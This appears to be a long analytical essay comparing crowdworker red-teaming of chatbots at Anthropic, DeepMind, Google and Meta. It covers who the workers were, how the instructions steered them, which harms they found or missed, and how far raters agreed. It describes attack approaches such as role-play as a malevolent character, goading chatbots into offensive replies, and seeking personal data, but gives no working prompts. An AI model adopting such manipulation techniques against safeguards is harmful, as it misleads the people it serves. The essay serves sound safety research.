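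Ganguli and colleagues describe White workers as "slightly over-represented", comparing 79% of workers with a census estimate of 75.8%. That estimate appears to include Hispanic people who identify as White. KSL's *America by the numbers*, a news summary of Census Bureau estimates, gives a nearly identical White share of 75.5% for July 2022, which overlaps with the Hispanic share of nearly one in five. But Anthropic listed "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish" as an alternative to "White or Caucasian", so workers who chose White had not chosen the Hispanic option. The closer comparison is with non-Hispanic White adults, who make up about 62% of all adults, and it gives a gap of about 17 percentage points instead of three.

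### One Hispanic respondent where the census implies 18

Hispanic people made up 16.0% of Americans aged 25 and over, so a representative group of 115 would have had about 18 Hispanic members, but Anthropic's had one. The chance of a random sample of that size including one or none is less than one in a million.

Anthropic's form may have hidden some Hispanic workers. The ethnicity answers add up to exactly 115, so each person apparently gave a single answer. Ganguli and colleagues say their survey used census categories, and most of the labels do match, but the U.S. Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately from race. Someone who was both White and Hispanic could report both on the census but had to choose one on Anthropic's form.

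The form is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the real number of Hispanic workers to be 18, 17 of them must not have chosen the one option that named them. Some may have done so. If all 17 chose White instead, 77 workers, or 67%, would be White and not Hispanic, which is fairly close to the national figure. The surplus of White workers and the shortage of Hispanic workers are therefore largely the same discrepancy, and Anthropic could have measured its size by asking about race and Hispanic origin separately.

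### Age and education

Nobody in the survey was under 25 and only two people were 65 or over. A representative group would have had about 14 people in the younger group and 25 in the older one. People between 35 and 54 made up 57% of respondents, compared with 32% of American adults.

The largest gap in the survey is in education. Ganguli and colleagues report that 66% of workers had at least a college degree, against 32.9% in the census. This gap partly reflects the wording of the question. The census figure counts bachelor's degrees and above, but Anthropic offered "College degree" as an answer without separating four-year degrees from two-year associate degrees. About 48% of Americans aged 25 and over had an associate degree or higher in 2022. Depending on how the workers read the question, the gap between the workers in the published table and the US population is somewhere between 16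 and 29 points.

Anthropic's workers were better educated than Americans overall, and their racial mix explains only a little of the difference. The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) reported that 41.9% of non-Hispanic White adults, 28.1% of Black adults, 61.0% of Asian adults and 20.6% of Hispanic adults had a bachelor's degree in 2021. At those rates, about 44 of the 108 respondents in these four groups, or 41%, would have been graduates.

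Some minorities were well represented. Nineteen of the 115 workers, or 16.5%, said they were gay, lesbian or bisexual, which is probably a higher share than among American adults. Nine reported a disability, most often difficulty walking, and none reported difficulty hearing.

### Problems with the survey

The survey was already out of date when Anthropic published it as a description of the red team. The same 115 answers appear in the paper that Bai and colleagues released in April 2022, but workers went on writing attacks until June, so the survey leaves out anyone who joined in the last two months.

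The percentages that Ganguli and colleagues discuss also differ from those in their own table. They write that 79% of workers were White and 66% had degrees, while the table gives 81.7% and, adding its two categories of graduate, 64.3%. The earlier paper suggests why. Bai and colleagues list the 115 general workers beside 28 select workers:

| | General workers | Select workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
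| Respondents | 115 | 28 | 143 |
| White | 94 (81.7%) | 19 (67.9%) | 113 (79.0%) |
| College degree or higher | 74 (64.3%) | 20 (71.4%) | 94 (65.7%) |
| Hispanic | 1 (0.9%) | 1 (3.6%) | 2 (1.4%) |
| Aged 18–24 | 0 (0%) | 2 (7.1%) | 2 (1.4%) |

Both figures in the text match the combined group when rounded. Ganguli and colleagues very probably calculated them from all 143 people but printed a table of only 115. The mistake makes White people look less over-represented in the text than in the table, but it changes nothing important. Even in the combined group, only two people were Hispanic and only two were under 25.

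A more serious problem is that 209 of the 324 red teamers do not appear in the table. The whole team was 94% White if all of the missing people were White, and 29% White if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but any estimate for the whole team depends heavily on how closely the missing people resembled those who answered. For Hispanic workers to have matched their national share, about 52 of the 324 would have had to be Hispanic. That would mean about 51 of the 209 missing people, or nearly a quarter, compared with one of the 115 who answered.

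Ganguli and colleagues do not explain why so many people are missing from the survey. People who tried the task once may have left before Anthropic sent it, or had little reason to fill it in. If so, the respondents are mostly regulars, and the survey would represent the people who wrote most of the attacks better than it represents everyone who took part.

The survey was anonymous, so nobody can connect workers' backgrounds with the kinds of attack they wrote or how well the attacks worked, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. A group's share of the respondents may also differ greatly from its share of the attacks, because about 50 people wrote some 80% of them. For example, ten respondents, or 8.7%, were Black. They would have written less than 1% of the attacks if all ten were occasional workers, who averaged 28 attacks each, and about 16% if all ten were among the most prolific, who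 averaged 620.

Anonymity was a reasonable choice because Anthropic was asking people about their sexuality and health while paying them to write things they would not want linked to them. But the survey could have asked how many attacks each person had made, using a few broad ranges. The answers would have shown whether frequent participants differed from the rest without revealing who had written what.

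Careless answers are a smaller concern. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2022) surveyed workers on CrowdFlower, a rival to MTurk, and included questions to catch inattentive respondents. Among workers in the United States, 20% failed these checks in the first round and 14% in the second. Anthropic mentions no such checks in its survey, but its MTurk workers had strong records on the platform and were probably more careful than most.

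### Compared with other MTurk workers

MTurk itself accounts for some of these differences. In the research Posch and colleagues review, MTurk workers in the United States were better educated and somewhat younger than the public, but had lower incomes. They were more representative of the country than the volunteers researchers typically recruit in person, but less representative than carefully constructed national panels. One of the reviewed studies concluded that psychologists could reasonably use MTurk in place of their usual volunteers, but should not treat its workers as representative of a country.

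Anthropic's workers fit this description on education but not on age. MTurk workers tend to be young, and political scientists who compared them with a large national election survey found that MTurk was good at reaching people the survey struggled to reach, such as young Asian men. Anthropic's 115 respondents included nobody under 25 and only three Asian people. Anthropic required the Masters qualification, which probably excluded most of the young adults on MTurk, since a 20-year-old has had little time to build the necessary record. The select workers offer some support for this explanation. About half of them came from Upwork, where the requirement did not apply, and two of the 28 were under 25.

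### What the developers did not ask

The published results of Anthropic's survey cover gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, but not politics, religion, income, languages, region or whether the person was born in the United States. DeepMind reported household income and accepted only people whose first language was English. Google reported neither politics nor religion, although it listed "Jewish" as an ethnicity for the people who wrote its conversations.

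Politics and religion are the most surprising omissions. Anthropic left each worker to decide what was harmful, and Americans disagree about that along political and religious lines at least as much as by age or sex. A developer that knows 82% of its workers are White still cannot tell whether they are mostly secular liberals, mostly churchgoing conservatives or an even mixture. Researchers had already compared the politics of MTurk workers with those of the wider electorate, so the questions were not hard to ask. Anthropic had also asked about sexuality and disability on an anonymous form, so it could probably have asked about politics and religion too, although a company might reasonably hesitate to collect such sensitive information about its contractors.

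### DeepMind's and Google's workers

The next table compares Anthropic's two groups with the people who worked on DeepMind's Sparrow and Google's LaMDA.

| | Anthropic, general | Anthropic, select | DeepMind | Google, writers | Google, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | US | US | UK | US | US |
| Women | 52% | 46% | 54% | 37% | 46% |
| White | 82% | 68% | 81% | 62% | 41% |
| Black | 9% | 4% | 4% | 13% | 27% |
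| Asian | 3% | 11% | 8% | 22% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 4% | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| Under 25 | 0% | 7% | 11% | 6% | 11% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Degree | 64% | 71% | 100% | 91% | 77% |

DeepMind and Anthropic had almost identical proportions of White workers, but only DeepMind's group matched its country's population on this measure. The 2021 census found that about 82% of people in England and Wales were White. DeepMind's group differed more from the public in education than any other group did, because DeepMind required a degree. Glaese and colleagues report that 34% of its participants also had a postgraduate degree. They combine the people who attacked the chatbot with those who rated its replies, and give percentages without saying how many people answered.

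Many of Google's writers worked for a technology company, and the group as a whole resembled that kind of workforce. Sixty percent were men, 56% were aged 25 to 34, and 91% had a degree. Google's published percentages combine volunteers and crowdworkers, so the make-up of the 20 crowdworkers, the closest counterparts to Anthropic's red team, is unknown.

Google's raters were the only group in which White people were a minority. Black people made up 27% of the raters, about twice their share of the population, and 13% of the raters said they were American Indian or Alaska Native, compared with roughly 1% of the country. Google let people choose several ethnicities, which inflates these numbers somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the differences. Google aimed for a representative mix but overrepresented some groups relative to the census, though whether that was a mistake depends on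 whom the raters were supposed to represent.

### Which population should they have resembled?

Ganguli and colleagues listed questions they wished the field had settled before they began, the first of which was "Who should red team and why?" They compared their workers with the US population, but did not argue that this was the right comparison.

A country's population is a practical benchmark because governments publish detailed figures, which outsiders can use to check a developer's claims, and because those figures change slowly enough to compare one project with the next. There is also a democratic argument for it. A widely used chatbot affects people who never chose it, and if ordinary people's judgements set its limits, everyone has some claim to be among those people. But a small group that mirrors a country contains almost nobody from its smallest minorities. About 0.5% of American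 adults in the NCES figures are American Indian or Alaska Native, so a proportional red team of 324 would include one or two, and the 50 people who wrote most of the attacks would probably include none.

A developer might instead want workers who resemble the chatbot's users. Google took this view when it acknowledged that its crowdworkers might not reflect LaMDA's user base. Bai and colleagues write that their preference model's scores should predict what users prefer, provided that the workers represent those users well. Otherwise, a rising score means only that the chatbot is getting better at pleasing people like the workers. But in 2022 Anthropic had not yet released a chatbot to the public, so it had no users to match. Users are also a poor guide to some harms, because someone who asks for a vicious joke about a neighbour may like the answer even if it would hurt the neighbour.

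A third comparison is with the people likely to attack the system in earnest, since red teaming began as a way to imitate an enemy. These people might be bored teenagers, fraudsters, political extremists or skilled programmers, and there is no census of them. They differ from the wider population mostly in motive and technical knowledge, so matching a red team to them on race or sex would achieve little. Age is probably an exception. A red team with nobody under 25 may not represent the people who try to make chatbots misbehave in their spare time very well, but the shortage of people over 65 matters much less here.

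That shortage matters a great deal if the workers should resemble the people whom harmful output would hurt. Older people are frequent targets of fraud, and ethnic and religious minorities are frequent targets of abuse. People who have experienced such abuse may recognise a coded insult that others read as harmless. On this view, a developer should deliberately recruit more people from vulnerable groups than their share of the population, and Google's raters come closest to the mix this would produce. The drawback is that the people whom the material is most likely to hurt would read the most of it. Somebody would also have to decide in advance which groups are at risk.

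Recruiting them is not enough if the developer then lets the majority decide, as Google did with its three raters for each reply. If a group makes up a share *p* of the raters and the developer assigns them at random, the chance that at least two of the three belong to that group is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

For a group with 16% of the raters, the Hispanic share of American adults, this comes to about 7%. For a group with 27%, the share of Black raters on LaMDA, it is only 18%. On most replies, raters from either group could be outvoted when they rejected something that offended them, even though Google had recruited both groups in proportion to their share of the population or above it. Anthropic trained on individual workers' choices without a vote, so a minority's judgements counted in proportion to the number of comparisons its members made. This gives a minority influence only if its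 members are among the workers, and only one of Anthropic's 115 respondents said they were Hispanic.

The right population to compare workers with depends on their task. People who write attacks should resemble attackers, while those who judge which answer is worse should resemble the people who will use the chatbot or be harmed by its output. Google gave these tasks to separate groups, so it could have recruited each to match a different population. Anthropic's workers did both, so no single population was the right one for them to match. The absence of anyone under 25 is a weakness in every comparison, because there are young adults among citizens, users, attackers and victims.

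## What were they told to do, and how did the instructions steer them?

Anthropic told its red teamers to make the chatbot behave badly and mostly let them decide how, while DeepMind gave its participants one rule at a time to target. Google and Meta gave more guidance than Anthropic but did not assign targets. DeepMind also compared its targeted instructions with a more open one. Participants got the chatbot to break a rule more often when the instructions named it, but the more open instruction led them to harms that the rules did not cover.

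### Anthropic's open request

Anthropic titled the task "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". In the opening lines, which Bai and colleagues reproduce, it told workers that it had designed the assistant to be helpful, but that their goal was to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". According to Ganguli and colleagues, workers also saw a short list of example topics. Anthropic asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic in each attack.

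Asking workers not to swear discouraged an easy and uninformative attack. Xu and colleagues note that Meta's chatbots often copied what a user had just typed, so a worker could sometimes get a chatbot to use bad language by using it first. About 40% of the messages in Meta's conversations were offensive, and the workers wrote two-thirds of those. Most of the workers' offensive messages were hate speech, personal attacks or milder offence without profanity, so asking them not to swear would probably have prevented only some of these messages.

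Anthropic left "harmful" undefined partly because the researchers considered it complex and subjective. Bai and colleagues add that they wanted to test their training methods, not to settle what harmlessness means. They did have two kinds of failure in mind: helping someone with a harmful goal, such as robbing a bank, and using toxic language. These call for different attacks, since getting toxic language requires provoking the chatbot, but asking politely may work better for getting help with a robbery.

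The task's wording emphasized toxic language. "Obnoxious" and "offensive" both describe rudeness, and only "harmful" covers the robbery. A worker who read the screen quickly could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic mainly wanted insults. Nobody tried the same task with different adjectives, so the size of the wording's effect is unknown.

Anthropic was more willing to set standards in its other task, in which workers asked for ordinary help. It linked to detailed guidance with worked examples, where it told workers that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Workers who did both tasks would have had this partial definition of bad behaviour from the company, while those who only did red teaming had to rely on their own.

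Workers did not know which chatbot they were attacking. This made the comparison between chatbots fairer, because someone who expected a well-defended model might have given up sooner or counted a mild reply as a success. Regular workers could probably still recognise the rejection-sampling models, though, because those were slow to reply.

### Extra advice for the select workers

Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its select workers a Slack message with suggestions for both tasks. For red teaming, the company encouraged them to look for new ways to trick the chatbot, such as talking as if it had a history or abilities it did not have. The company also suggested testing the chatbot's honesty with nonsensical questions and treating factual errors on important subjects as harmful.

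The last suggestion changed what the workers were looking for. Suppose one reply was rude and the other was polite but confidently wrong about a medicine. A worker with only the basic instructions might well have chosen the rude reply as more harmful, while a worker who had read the message had a reason to choose the polite one. Anthropic would have used either choice as an example of what people find harmful.

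The select workers also discussed difficult cases with the researchers on Slack, which probably made their judgements more alike and closer to the researchers' own. They therefore had a fuller idea of harm than the rest of the red team.

### Google's definitions and Meta's guess about the public

Google gave its participants written definitions. Thoppilan and colleagues report that an "unsafe utterance" meant a statement that was harmful, biased, misinformative, incomprehensible or otherwise undesirable. This definition was based on a list of 22 kinds of content under three headings: risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. The list included content that few people would think of as unsafe without prompting, such as advice about retirement planning or a statement in favour of a political party.

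Each session covered one kind of conversation, and each conversation had to last five to ten exchanges of one message and one reply. In the natural sessions, participants could talk about anything. In the sensitive sessions, they chose a topic they considered controversial, polarising, inappropriate or uncomfortable. In the adversarial sessions, Google asked them to provoke unsafe statements and suggested having conversations they would not feel comfortable having in real life. It told them that the chatbot had no safety filters switched on, so they had reason to expect that an attack could work.

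Meta's workers had to keep the conversation natural while they goaded the chatbot. Conversations ran to 14 messages, about seven from each side, so workers had time to build up to an attack. They also guessed how much of the population would find a reply unsafe, choosing from four options: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or more than half.

This question asks workers to predict other people's reactions, and they may answer it differently from a question about their own. A worker who is not offended by a joke about a small religious group can still record that others would be. However, the workers had no polling to consult, so each estimate depended on one person's impression of the public, and people tend to know least about the groups they rarely meet. Meta then trained its filter to classify messages as either offensive or inoffensive, so the filter could not distinguish a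 reply that would offend a few people from one that would offend most.

### One rule at a time at DeepMind

DeepMind first told participants that its chatbot, Sparrow, sometimes broke a particular rule, and quoted the rule. In an example shown by Glaese and colleagues, the rule forbids Sparrow to make assumptions about the user. DeepMind asked participants to pick a topic where Sparrow might break the rule, hold a "reasonable conversation", and try to steer it towards a violation. Sparrow had 23 rules, and participants got a different one for each conversation, so the researchers kept each rule short and understandable without the others.

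Changing the rule each time probably prevented some of the repetition that Anthropic saw, because workers couldn't reuse a template for insults when the next task was to get legal advice.

DeepMind could also decide how much attention to give each rule. It collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions but 284 for the rule against sexual aggression, because it turned to the rules about more harmful content later and limited how much of that content it gathered. At Anthropic, these proportions depended largely on the workers' choices.

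| Developer | Goal given to participants | What counted as a failure | Length requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Make the AI behave badly | Whatever the worker thought harmful | Four rounds |
| Meta | Talk naturally, but goad the chatbot into unsafe replies | Worker's judgement, with an estimate of how many people would agree | 14 messages |
| Google | Provoke unsafe statements (adversarial sessions) | A written definition with 22 kinds of content | Five to ten exchanges |
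| DeepMind | Get the chatbot to break one named rule | A violation of that rule | – |

### DeepMind's experiment with the two kinds of instruction

Glaese and colleagues compared specific and general instructions using 1,078 conversations with their chatbot before they trained it to follow the rules. Participants tried to break one specific rule in 538 conversations and a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful", in the other 540. DeepMind showed those given the general rule its specific harm rules as examples, much as Google had shown its participants a list.

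The software randomly assigned each conversation one of two versions of the chatbot. The versions had different prompts (hidden text that demonstrates how the chatbot should behave), and one prompt made violations more likely.

Other people then rated the conversations against all the rules, including the general one. Two raters independently judged each conversation on each rule. To avoid fatigue, no rater judged more than five rules per conversation. The comparison depended on these ratings because participants normally reported only on the rule they had tried to break. Without the ratings, DeepMind would not have known how often people with the general instruction had broken, say, the rule on threats.

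Participants were more likely to get the chatbot to break a rule when DeepMind had specifically asked them to. Some of this difference was inevitable, because a person assigned the rule on threats spends the whole conversation on threats, while a person who may pursue any harm will usually pursue something else. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can direct people's effort, which was what DeepMind wanted to know, but not that specific instructions uncover more harm in total.

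More surprisingly, the difference between the groups was especially large for the rule against giving financial advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that people with the general instruction seldom thought of trying to break this rule, even though it was on their list. They probably read the list and then tried what the word "harmful" brought to mind, which didn't include financial advice. The researchers counted only violations, so some people may have tried and failed. But both groups faced the same chatbot, and it is hard to see why broader instructions would make people much worse at getting financial advice from it.

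If so, a developer cannot assume that listing a harm will get people to test for it. DeepMind had to assign the rule to get enough attempts to break it.

### What the general instruction found

Specific rules have the opposite weakness, because researchers can assign only the rules they have already written. DeepMind's researchers had based their harm rules on published research about the risks of language models. To find what those rules had left out, they searched 566 conversations in which participants had tried to make the model break the general rule.

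The researchers first looked for conversations that seemed harmful but had not clearly broken any specific rule. In 31 cases, the participant reported causing harm, but the two raters did not both find a violation of any one specific rule. In another five, the participant did not report harm, but both raters thought the chatbot had broken the general rule. One of the paper's authors confirmed that 19 of these 36 conversations contained harms that the rules did not cover.

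That is about 3.4% of the conversations. It is a minimum, because the search skipped any conversation in which both raters saw a violation of a specific rule, even if the chatbot had also done something new. On the other hand, a single researcher made the final decision, and the 19 cases range from advice on poisoning people to the remark that some people look funny. The serious cases still show a gap in the instructions, since none of DeepMind's 23 rules plainly prohibited helping someone commit murder.

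The paper does not explain why the search covered 566 conversations when the experiment had only 540 with the general instruction. The extra 26 may have come from an earlier trial or another round of collection. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because 19 out of 540 would be 3.5%.

### Which instruction gave more usable judgements?

Specific rules also helped raters agree. When DeepMind combined their answers into whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59). For the general rule, on the same conversations, it was 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even 0.53 is only moderate agreement, and raters agreed less about subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

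DeepMind's researchers then used the 538 specific-rule conversations to train two classifiers to detect whether the chatbot had broken any rule. One read the text of each rule and judged separately whether it had been broken, and the other learned only whether a conversation was safe or unsafe overall. The researchers scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random bad conversation above a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

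| Training data used | Judges each rule separately | Judges safety overall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that judged each rule separately did better with half the data than the other classifier did with all of it. This could also benefit workers, because a company that needs fewer examples can expose fewer people to harmful material. But only the first classifier could draw on what the language model had already learned about the words in each rule, so some of the improvement may have come from this difference in design rather than from the separate judgements.

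### Choosing between open and directed instructions

An open instruction lets people attack the chatbot wherever it seems weakest. In the data DeepMind used to train its rule classifier, 22% of the ratings for the general harm rule recorded a violation, more than for any single rule on hate, stereotypes or professional advice. The rate was 16% for the financial advice rule and 9% for the threats rule. These rates are only loosely comparable, because DeepMind collected the conversations from different models over time and a broad rule is easier to break than a narrow one. Still, the higher rate for general harm is what we would expect if people pick easier targets when they are free to choose.

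Open attacks are useful for finding the worst problems quickly, but their results are harder to interpret. If none of a thousand open attacks involves financial advice, the developer can't tell whether the chatbot's financial advice is terrible or excellent. If a hundred people try to get financial advice and 16 succeed, the developer has a failure rate and examples to train on.

Ganguli and colleagues observed no attacks that asked for malicious programs, even though Anthropic had partly trained its models on computer code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but preferred to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity, and they admit that the right balance is unclear. They suggest that it may be worth combining open attacks with an existing list of harms.

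DeepMind's results support using both open attacks and assigned rules, probably starting with open attacks. A developer could then write rules for any new harms that appear, and assign those rules along with any listed harms that people had ignored. The open attacks would need to continue, because each new list will also leave some harms out. The main burden is careful reading. DeepMind could identify 36 candidates from 566 conversations only because it had paid people to rate every conversation against every rule, which it did not normally do.

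### Gaps that come from the wording

A type of attack can be missing from a dataset because of the instructions as well as because of who wrote the attacks. DeepMind recruited everyone in its experiment under the same requirements, and changing the instruction was enough to change how often they got the model to break the rule on financial advice. Those with the general instruction all had degrees and presumably knew what financial advice was. Recruiting different people will sometimes fill gaps in a dataset, and Anthropic's survey respondents were mostly white, middle-aged and educated. But a different group might have made little difference in DeepMind's experiment if they had also read the word "harmful" and thought of insults.

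There may have been no attacks involving code because few of Anthropic's workers could program. Ganguli and colleagues think that involving more specialists might have produced such attacks. It's also possible that workers who could program never considered it, because Anthropic had asked them to make an assistant *say* bad things, and writing a program does not sound like saying something. Anthropic could have tested which explanation was right by asking some randomly chosen workers to request malicious code. If they had produced plausible attacks, the original wording would have been at least partly to blame. If they had not known where to start, Anthropic would have needed to recruit different people.

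Such a gap can also go unnoticed when the developer tests the finished chatbot. Google measured LaMDA's safety on 1,166 conversations set aside from its own adversarial sessions. If the instructions led few participants to try to provoke a certain harm, that harm would be rare in both the training data and the test, and the chatbot could score well without learning to avoid it.

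## Which harms did they find, and which did they miss?

Anthropic's workers mostly tried to get chatbots to express prejudice, insult people or help with violence. Few of their attempts involved child abuse, self-harm, trafficking or terrorism, and apparently none asked for malicious code. The workers also missed at least one effective method of attack that Anthropic's own staff found. Researchers who later reused this kind of data often ended up with the same gaps.

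### What Anthropic's workers tried

The Upwork freelancers who rated a sample of 1,000 conversations for Anthropic, about 3% of the total, also recorded what the attacks were about, each choosing up to two of 20 topic tags per conversation. Ganguli and colleagues based the tags on published lists of language-model harms, internet companies' content-moderation guidelines, and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data.

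The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Several of these overlap, and a racist insult could count as discrimination, hate speech and bullying, so the workers' attempts were probably less varied than the list suggests.

Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse. The sample is too small to reveal much about rare harms. If 39 of the 38,961 attacks involved a particular harm, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one, and more than a third of samples that size would contain none.

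Reviewers also used the tag "Other" often, even though the researchers had based the list of tags partly on their own data. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to be comprehensive.

The sample came from two of the 12 models that workers attacked. Half the conversations were with the largest model that had no safety training beyond examples of good behaviour, and half were with the largest RLHF model. Workers did not know which model they were attacking, so they probably tried similar subjects on all of them. But their success rates depended on the model, so the sample's rates may not apply to the other ten.

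### How often the attempts worked

The number of attempts at each harm mainly reflects what the workers thought to try, while the success rate reflects the chatbot's weaknesses. Suppose workers try to get hate speech 300 times and succeed 60 times, and ask for help with fraud 20 times and succeed 12 times. The developer gets five times as many examples of hate speech as of fraud, but a request for help with fraud is three times as likely to succeed.

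Of the attacks with Anthropic's five most common tags, those tagged as non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often. Ganguli and colleagues suggest these attacks may have been subtler. A request for help with a lie can be harder to recognise than a demand for a racial slur, because it can look much like an ordinary request for advice.

The researchers also mapped the whole dataset. They used one of their language models to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, then reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional chart, so that conversations with similar meanings tended to sit close together. Judging by the clusters, requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. The researchers also found small clusters on animal abuse and on clever ways of drawing out misinformation.

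Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They argue that crowds with limited time stick to risks where they can succeed easily, so more complex risks may go completely untested. Anthropic's results only partly fit this argument. Workers very often tried to get offensive language, although asking about violence seemed to work better. Insults were easy to think of, which may have influenced workers' choices more than how often insults worked.

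The number of attempts and the success rate don't measure how serious a harm is. Workers recorded how strongly they preferred one reply to the other, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences. They weighted the remaining comparisons equally in training, so a choice between two tasteless jokes counted as much as a choice between two answers about killing someone.

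### Attempts to obtain personal information

The map also contained a cluster of 916 attacks, about 2.4% of the total, in which workers tried to obtain personal information such as addresses and social security numbers. Ganguli and colleagues found that the chatbot had invented some of the information it gave. In one conversation it supplied a name and address, but the address did not exist and the researchers found no public connection to the name. They could not easily check other details, such as driving licence numbers.

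The workers were in a worse position to judge whether the chatbot had exposed anyone's personal details. Language models can memorise such details from their training text, and a real address looks much like an invented one. A worker who received an address could reasonably report success without knowing whether it was real.

When Anthropic removed possible personal information from the public data, it very probably removed more successful attacks than failed ones, because a refusal usually contains no address for a text filter to catch. Estimates of how often the chatbots gave out personal details are therefore probably too low if they are based on the public data.

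### Meta's focus on offensive language

Meta's project covered a narrower range of harms. Xu and colleagues asked a separate group of crowdworkers to sort the offensive messages into four types: hate speech against a group, personal attacks on an individual, profanity, and other offensive content. Workers trying to break the chatbot used hate speech and content in the "other" category more than personal attacks or profanity. The researchers note that people can express the two more common types more indirectly.

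This breakdown covers the workers' messages, not the chatbots' replies. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of inoffensive ones. About 79% of the conversations contained at least one offensive reply. That figure is not comparable with the 35% of attacks that Anthropic's workers considered successful, because each of Meta's conversations gave the chatbot about seven chances to reply offensively.

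The results also depended heavily on which chatbot a worker faced. About 10% of replies were offensive when Meta protected its main chatbot with one of its better filters, compared with 90% when it gave a chatbot a hostile style.

A polite answer that helps someone commit a burglary or reveals where a person lives does not clearly fit any of Meta's four types. Anthropic's workers looked for both kinds of answer, although offensive language dominated both projects.

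### Subjects and methods that were missing

Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to exploit the models' training on computer code. As a result, the red-team data apparently contained no examples that could train Anthropic's preference model to score a malicious program lower than a refusal to write one.

Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found successful methods that were absent from the released data. One was role-play, in which the attacker asks the chatbot to speak as a malevolent character. The RLHF model complied and produced offensive output because it had been trained to be helpful, and playing a part on request is usually helpful.

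Topic tags could not have exposed this gap, because a racist reply gets the same tag whether the attacker asked for it directly or through role-play. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of attempts at hate speech and still lack a method that works well. Finding such a gap requires sorting the attacks by technique as well as by subject.

The staff had advantages over the crowd. They knew how Anthropic had trained each model, so they could look for ways to exploit that training, and they could keep returning to the same model to refine an idea. The workers got models at random, so they had less chance to learn how any one model behaved.

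Another omission was copyright and trademarks, which the specialists who red teamed DALL·E 2 for OpenAI included among their categories of harm. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they neither found nor considered these harms. A worker whose task is to make a chatbot say bad things has little reason to make it reproduce a long passage from a novel, since that wouldn't insult anyone.

### Telling a dangerous answer from a wrong one

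Some workers asked the models how to make weapons or illegal drugs. Ganguli and colleagues note that judging the replies takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and they did not know whether the workers had it.

A worker without this knowledge may report success because the chatbot produced a confident list of steps, even if the steps would not work. They may also overlook a brief, dull reply that contains the one fact a dangerous person lacked. Wrong answers can still be dangerous, since someone who follows bad instructions for handling chemicals could be badly hurt.

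These mistakes affect training as well as the measured success rate. Suppose one reply gives long, detailed instructions that are wrong, and the other gives short instructions that are correct. A worker will probably mark the long reply as more harmful, and the preference model will learn to give the correct instructions a better score. Over many such choices, the model could learn to judge how dangerous an answer sounds instead of how dangerous it is.

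Anthropic tried asking workers how harmful the replies were and how easily somebody could act on them. The researchers saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them. Guessing by many of the workers would explain the lack of signal, but so could confusing questions.

Workers' behaviour in the helpfulness task also suggests that they judged replies partly by appearance. Bai and colleagues told them to reward honest answers but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The preference model had a similar weakness. In one test, it gave a much higher score to a polished but inaccurate account of American presidential elections than to a reply whose writer admitted not knowing. People had written both replies, but the model had been trained only on machine-written ones, which may partly explain the error.

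Ganguli and colleagues propose asking specialist organisations to red team particular subjects, and letting workers flag attacks that need an expert to judge them. Flagging would probably take less expert time, because the experts would read only a small part of the data. But it depends on workers recognising when they don't know enough to judge an attack themselves.

The problem continued after these early projects. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, all with a background in computer science. Some were unsure whether a chatbot's reply to a dangerous question counted as harmful if the instructions it gave were fictional. One said that judging an answer about poison gas required a professional, but none of the 22 reported working on red teaming with experts from outside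 computer science.

### How far people agreed

Even when a judgement needed no special knowledge, people often disagreed. Ganguli and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often people agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here P is the average share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Krippendorff's alpha, which Meta used, is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

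| Judgement | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How successful was the attack, from 0 to 4? | Anthropic's attacker and three reviewers | Kappa 0.32 |
| Did the attack succeed (3 or 4)? | Anthropic's attacker and three reviewers | Kappa 0.49 |
| Did the attack succeed (3 or 4)? | Anthropic's three reviewers only | Kappa 0.55 |
| Which of two replies is better? | Anthropic's researchers and workers | About 63% agreement |
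| Which types of offensive language does the message contain? | At least three Meta crowdworkers | Alpha 0.41 |
| Is the message offensive? | At least three Meta crowdworkers | Alpha 0.53 |

The lowest kappa makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. Standard Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the ratings, so it counts a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing just as much as a 0 and a 4. Reducing the scale to yes or no removes the small differences between ratings on the same side of the dividing line, which helps explain the rise from 0.32 to 0.49.

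A kappa of 0.49 still leaves a lot of disagreement. If raters called about 35% of attacks successful, two of them would agree by chance about 55% of the time, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they actually agreed about 77% of the time.

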